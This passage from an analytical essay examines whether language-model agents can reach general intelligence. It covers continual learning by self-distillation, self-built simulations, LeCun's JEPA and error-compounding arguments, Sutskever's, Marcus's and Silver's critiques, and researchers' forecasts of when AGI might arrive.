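
Self-distillation on programming raised the mathematics score by 17 points, a large transfer that GRPO did not produce. Self-distillation on mathematics lowered the logic score by 7 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the damage is greatest in subjects similar enough to the training for the update to affect them but too different to benefit. If this holds more widely, an agent that learned one company's accounting could become worse at another's.

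Neither experiment distilled a stretch of real work. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that comes closer. A model extracts lessons from recorded sessions in a user's environment, and the developer distils them into the weights. During training, the model reads the record up to some point and writes only its next response, so nobody has to restart the user's environment. This addresses the repeatability problem, but training doesn't show what the new response would have led to.

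*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a distilled model the instructions it had already absorbed often made it perform worse, even on problems it could solve without them. An extra training step that keeps the model's answers consistent with and without the instructions reduced the harm in 12 of 14 tests.

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the user approved, the developer would distil the whole week into the model. But a user can approve work that contains a hidden mistake, and a single verdict doesn't show which lessons are good and which are bad. Learning this way also raises a safety concern. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi told an audience at Davos that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

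### Rehearsing in a home-made simulation

Patel's more speculative remedy, which he calls dreaming, is for the model to build its own simulation of the job and practise in it. He cites as a precedent EfficientZero, a game-playing program that could probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played it for two hours. EfficientZero made up for scarce experience with computation, playing through dozens of simulated steps for every step in the real game.

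Sutton and Javed want something similar, despite their low opinion of simulators. Javed says agents should learn from simulators they make themselves, because an agent that keeps learning can correct its simulator when it doesn't match reality. They therefore disagree with the laboratories mostly about who builds the simulator and whether it keeps changing.

Rehearsal can't supply facts that the agent never observed. Suppose an agent has made ten sales calls and three succeeded. It builds a simulation in which 30% of customers say yes, and practises 10,000 calls. If the real calls were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the practice doesn't narrow this range. The agent becomes very good at selling to simulated customers, whose behaviour it has partly invented. This is much less of a problem in Atari games, because their rules never change and two hours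 of play reveals a lot about them.

Dreaming would require a system to model a particular user's workplace from a few days of experience, then test the agent in the real workplace. SPADE and EnvFactory show that models already have some of the necessary skill, but neither system did this.

### When would weight updates be unnecessary?

Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same six months of work at one company. Both would have the same long context and keep the same kind of notes, but a developer would also distil one copy's sessions into its weights every week. At the end of each month, both would attempt new tasks there.

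If the copy with fixed weights kept improving for all six months and ended up performing as well as the other, weight updates would be unnecessary for that job. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the other continued, Patel would be right that context isn't enough. The job would have to differ from anything in the agent's training, since otherwise both copies might do well from the start. It should also require a skill that is hard to put in a note, such as sensing when a customer is about to leave.

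If reinforcement learning also teaches models how to learn, copies saved later in training should improve faster during the six months. If they only start at a higher level, that would mean the training had covered more of the job in advance. Patel argued in December 2025 that no training can cover all of the job.

If a fixed model matched the other model only by keeping 2.4 terabytes of cache for each customer, that would settle the scientific question, but few employers would want to pay for that much storage. If the storage were cheap, the employer would have an agent that had learned the job, even if Hendrycks and colleagues did not count the cache as long-term memory.

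## Does general intelligence need a different kind of system?

Sutton is one of several prominent researchers who doubt that language models will become generally intelligent, however much reinforcement learning they get. Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver have each founded a company to build something different, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks on similar grounds since the 1990s. They disagree about what language models lack.

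### LeCun: predicting text is not planning

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. He explains what he thinks is wrong with language models in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. His case goes roughly like this:

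1. To handle a new situation, a system has to predict what its possible actions would lead to, then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
2. A language model does neither. It just writes one token after another.
3. Developers therefore have to train it for every situation it may meet.
4. There are endlessly many situations, so it will always fail in some that people find easy.

The second premise may be true of what LeCun calls a "pure LLM", but laboratories now sell agents that do more. The repair agent tests each change and tries something else if it fails. That is a kind of search, although the agent tries the changes in the environment rather than simulating them in the model. LeCun accepts that generating many answers and choosing the best is search, but calls it "very primitive". Trial and error in the environment works well in software, where an agent can undo a bad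 change, and much less well if the agent is driving a car.

An agent may also learn a world model that nobody designed. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that reliably achieves enough long goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The accuracy of such models outside software remains uncertain. LeCun says that language models are becoming "really good at generating code", but that this won't lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

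### Do errors have to compound?

LeCun argues that language models' errors compound because each token depends on the ones before it. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose instead that a model makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks looked a little like this, since it succeeded every time on some tasks and never on others of similar length.

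The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and once it has gone wrong, a 20% chance at each step of getting back on track. In the long run, it is on track this much of the time:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95%

The agent therefore has about a 95% chance of being on track at the end, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

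Some mistakes can't be corrected, such as deleting the only copy of a file. LeCun's arithmetic does apply to these mistakes. An agent that makes one every 1,000 steps on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. But the same arithmetic applies to people, and an agent can make fewer of these mistakes by checking before it deletes anything.

### Predicting in an abstract space

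LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is motivated by a difference between text and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens of thousands of them. But a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Most of the differences between these versions don't matter for planning, and many are impossible to predict.

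A JEPA has two main parts. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor takes the current representation, and in some versions an action, and predicts the next representation. If a camera films a robot pushing a cup in front of a tree, the cup's movement is predictable but the fluttering of the leaves isn't, so a good representation keeps information about the cup and drops most of the detail about the leaves. One danger is collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every frame. The predictor can then be right every time, but the representations contain no information about what is in the video.

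Working with representations can save a lot of computation. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC model takes about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, while a method that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

The largest test so far comes from LeCun's former laboratory at Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They kept the encoder fixed, having trained it earlier. To give the robot a task, they showed it a picture of the result they wanted. At each step, software tried out sequences of actions in the model and chose the one that ended nearest the goal:

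best actions = the sequence that minimises |predicted representation after H steps − representation of the goal picture|

This needs no reward and no practice at the particular task. The real robot grasped objects, lifted them and put them down elsewhere, and it succeeded more often with larger models. Only models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping an object. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

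These results support LeCun's claim that a system can plan with a learned world model, but they don't show that such systems will overtake language models. The tasks are far simpler than repairing a library, and the improvement came from scale, which LeCun says is not enough for language models. RoboJEPA's errors also compound, because it predicts several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in. Zholus and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model partly on its own predictions. Reinforcement learning similarly trains a language model on its own attempts, so neither system has to learn only from perfect examples.

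There is also some theory behind JEPA. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a May 2026 paper in which David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero prove that, under certain conditions, a version called LeJEPA recovers the real variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. One condition is that the training data must cover the possibilities evenly. In a simulation of a robot arm with two joints, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the data were collected evenly, but never more than 50% when they came from a reinforcement learning agent pursuing a goal.

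This could also be a problem for the laboratories' bet, because an agent that practises only a few goals sees only a small part of its world. But the result comes from one method in one simulation, and practising a wider variety of goals might fix the problem.

JEPA's results with language are more modest. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-weight model from December 2025, matched the best 2-billion-weight models at understanding images with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That makes VL-JEPA more efficient, but the result isn't evidence of a kind of intelligence that language models lack.

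### Is anything generally intelligent?

LeCun also objects to the phrase "general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we don't notice the problems we can't solve. For example, a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning system can be good at everything.

For example, suppose a system sees two coin tosses and has to guess the third. Averaged over the eight possible sequences of three tosses, every guessing rule is right half the time, so a rule that does better on some sequences must do worse on others.

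Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He agrees that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he thinks brains and AI foundation models are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He gives more weight to the fact that humans invented chess than to their imperfect play.

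According to Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, and that a brain which can compute anything in theory is still very inefficient at most problems. He has a point, because an old laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. But his standard is too strict, since nothing could meet it. The no free lunch theorems average over every possible world, most of which are random noise. A system only has to do well in worlds with some order, which is why Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight.

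The dispute also has little bearing on whether language models can match people. LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but he doesn't want to call that general intelligence.

### Sutskever: people learn better

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that this is a very fundamental problem (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

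Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers train them on every problem they can find. He says developers also often choose training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on benchmarks but make silly mistakes on real tasks. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

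Sutskever thinks people probably have a better way of learning, and not just more built-in knowledge. He accepts that people don't really learn vision and movement from so little, because evolution gave them a head start on skills that have mattered to animals for hundreds of millions of years. But he thinks evolution can't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, since these are so recent.

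This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space. Pretraining could also give a model a head start. When Patel asked what gave the second student an advantage before the 100 hours began, Sutskever said that some students just have "it".

Sutskever thinks a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, could help. For example, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows right away that something went wrong. But he also says a value function would only speed up what training can already do, so it wouldn't by itself fix the way models generalise. He has ideas about what would, but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

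### Marcus: reasoning needs symbols

Marcus thinks reliable reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules. A program that multiplies two numbers works as well on 50-digit numbers as on two-digit ones, because it applies the same rule to both. A neural network trained on short examples may do well on similar numbers but fail on longer ones. He therefore favours hybrid systems that combine a neural network with more structured parts.

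In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, Marcus said that the mind has parts that work in different ways, but that supporters of language models assume one method can do everything. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind system that only predicts the structures of biological molecules. He suggested that AGI may not be the right goal for now.

Agents that write and run code already meet part of his demand. An agent that has to count duplicate records in a database can write a short program, which the computer follows exactly, however large the database is. Astra wrote maze solvers for the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness let it run code. Such an agent is a hybrid system, though developers built it by giving a language model tools rather than by designing a new architecture.

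Marcus could reply that errors can still enter through the network, which has to decide whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same customer. If it decides wrongly, the program will run correctly and still give the wrong count. That's true, but it's a different objection, that the network uses symbols badly, and more training might improve that. Researchers could test how much symbols matter by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the ability to run code. Astra apparently didn't need to run code for its best ARC-AGI-3 score, although the formulas in its notes are symbols too.

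### Silver: learning without human text

Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, wants more reinforcement learning. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Fortune (2026) reports that he has often argued that reinforcement learning is the only way to create AI that surpasses human knowledge. According to NVIDIA, which is working with his company, he says researchers have largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what humans know. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, which is investing in the company, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that would use no pretraining or imitation and would discover everything by acting in a world built for it to learn in.

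AlphaZero is the best precedent, but it played against itself, so almost every game of Go had a winner to learn from, even when both sides played at random. Most tasks don't reward random actions this often. If an agent types at random on a keyboard with 30 keys, its chance of producing a particular 20-character command is about 1 in 3.5 × 10²⁹. It would almost certainly never succeed, so it would have nothing to learn from.

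Ineffable would therefore need a world in which easy successes lead gradually to difficult ones. DeepMind built one in XLand, but building one for language or chemistry would be much harder. Silver may be right that imitation limits what a system can discover, but starting from nothing isn't necessarily better. Laboratories already let models learn from the consequences of their actions after pretraining, and in the experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a model found shortcuts that its base version never found.

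### How the predictions have fared

Critics rarely name a score that would change their minds, but some of their claims imply that certain tests should stay difficult. For example, if models could handle only what they had trained on, they should keep failing ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's original puzzles that also uses a different rule for each one. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in September 2026.

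This result isn't conclusive, because OpenAI reported its own score and training on similar puzzles may have helped. But nobody can train a model on the exact rule of a hidden puzzle, so the result is still strong evidence against the idea that models can handle only situations they were trained for. The transfer experiments support the weaker claim that models get worse as tasks become less like their training.

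Marcus made a clearer prediction in his October 2025 talk, where he said that scaling had already begun to fade. His evidence was Meta's Llama 4, which "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he called "just okay". But the longest time horizon METR had measured roughly quadrupled in the six months after GPT-5's release, so overall progress did not fade. Marcus could still be right about pretraining alone, because laboratories rarely say how much of each new model's improvement came from it.

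| Claim | What followed | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: errors compound, so language models can't stay on course for long | Agents correct many of their own mistakes and complete some tasks that take people hours | Refuted as a general limit, but still relevant to irreversible mistakes |
| LeCun: developers must train language models for every situation | Large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden tasks have new rules | Refuted as stated, although models still do worse on less familiar tasks |
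| Marcus: scaling has begun to fade | Faster progress, with more use of reinforcement learning | Refuted for progress overall, unclear for pretraining |
| Marcus: models often fail outside their training | Smaller models lost skill in new environments, and agents did poorly at open-ended research | Yes, but how often they fail has changed a lot |
| Sutskever: models generalise much worse than people | Astra needed fewer actions than people in new games, after vastly more training | Yes for learning during training, but not for every kind of learning within a session |
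| LeCun and Sutskever: today's approach won't reach human-like intelligence | It keeps improving | Not yet testable |

The last claim may never get a fair test. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun's May 2025 statement that we won't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Any system that succeeds will probably also have reinforcement learning, tools and some kind of memory, so he could say it wasn't just a scaled-up language model. Sutskever said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but also that they would keep improving and might bring in enormous revenue. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years, so there may be little to check before 2030.

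The optimists' claims have a similar weakness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World, but he didn't say what the remaining 20 to 30% consisted of.

LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. He often points out that robots still can't do what any cat can. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, whereas the article's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours. RoboJEPA's training included 6,692 hours of robot actions, about 14 months of a person's waking life, and its real-world tests covered only grasping and moving objects. So LeCun may be right that language models learn physical skills poorly, but his alternative hasn't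 yet solved the problem either.

### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Someone who expects language models to reach AGI with a better memory could also have answered "unlikely". The report came out in March 2025, before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2.

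*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expects it in 2047. These dates are much later than most laboratory leaders expect, but they don't show which methods the experts think will work. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

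Views at Google DeepMind are more optimistic, though not uniform. Hassabis said in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). By May, he said AGI could arrive within four years, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed this to his growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. His co-founder Shane Legg thinks a "minimal AGI" that can do many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini programme, says models are strong at code and mathematics and their reasoning keeps getting more general, according to The Decoder.

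In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers at smaller companies what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, whose comparison with expert systems Patel had used against the laboratories, said that models might excel at everything people put into training environments and still fail outside them. But he thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that each new model seems like AGI and then feels "dumb after a month or so". He thinks research is still limited by whatever the models do worst, such as judging and checking their own work.

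Charlie O'Neill of Baseten focused on how far the current recipe is from the best possible learner. The gap matters because current methods might not have to reach general intelligence themselves. If they produced an agent slightly better than people at AI research, a laboratory could run hundreds of thousands of copies to look for a better method. AGI could then arrive soon even if LeCun or Sutskever is right that it needs a new kind of system.

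Sutskever's account of past breakthroughs gives this idea some support. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, trained on two GPUs, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. If the next breakthrough takes as little computing power to test, agents could try an enormous number of ideas. But Sutskever thinks good ideas are now scarcer than computing power, and the agents have been bad at coming up with them. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, many of their suggestions were usable but not very original, and running 100,000 copies would help much more if the copies had different ideas.
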